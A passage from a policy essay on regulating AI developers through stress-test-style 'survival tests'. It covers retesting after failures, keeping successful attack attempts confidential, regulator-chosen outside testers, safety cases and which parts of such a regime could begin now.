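A regulator could avoid many of these measurement problems by running tests without a pass mark. Developers would have less reason to hide weaknesses, and the regulator could try unusual scenarios. But Van Loo's cases show that organisations can learn about a weakness and still not fix it. Van Loo recommends mandatory exercises with outside oversight, more imaginative scenarios and real consequences.

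As a compromise, the regulator could require a developer that did badly to explain what went wrong, fix it and take another test within, say, 60 days. The developer would face restrictions only if it refused or made no progress. Suppose 11 of 1,000 attempts succeed in the first test and two in the second. The regulator may not know whether two is safe, but it has some evidence that the repairs worked. The second test should use new attempts, because otherwise the developer could block the original 11 without fixing the underlying weakness.

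The regulator would also have to decide how much to publish. For banks, the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) generally favours more disclosure, but warns that too much encourages strategic behaviour. The case for secrecy is stronger in AI, because details of a successful attempt could help criminals as well as developers. The regulator could publish the general scenario and each company's result, but keep the attempts confidential.

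### What could start now

Some parts of a survival test are ready for a trial, while others depend on measurements that don't yet exist:

| Part | Could start now | Needs research first |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The same theft and misuse scenarios for every developer, plus reverse stress tests | Whether these leave out worse dangers |
| Loss model | Outside testers try all the safeguards together | How often safeguards share a weakness, and how much harm each success causes |
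| Hurdle | A time limit for stopping a specified theft | A common unit of risk, and a level that justifies blocking a release |
| Consequence | Repairs and a second test; practised shutdown plans | Automatic limits based on a score |

Other industries already have requirements like those in the middle column. US aviation rules, for example, require major airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years. An airport can test whether its fire engines arrive on time without calculating the probability of a hijacking.

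The regulator, not the developer, should choose the outside testers, even if the developer pays them. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

A numerical hurdle for releasing a model is further away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the safety case, an approach used in aviation and medical devices, in which the developer must show with evidence that its product stays within a risk limit set by the regulator. Results from a common test would be useful evidence for a safety case, but the regulator would still have to set the limit. The report also warns that a safety case may leave out important risks.

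The overlap between safeguards is probably the easiest of the open research questions to study, because every test of the whole system produces data on it. The link between a successful misuse and the harm that follows is much harder to measure, because the most informative data would come from the disasters the test is meant to prevent.
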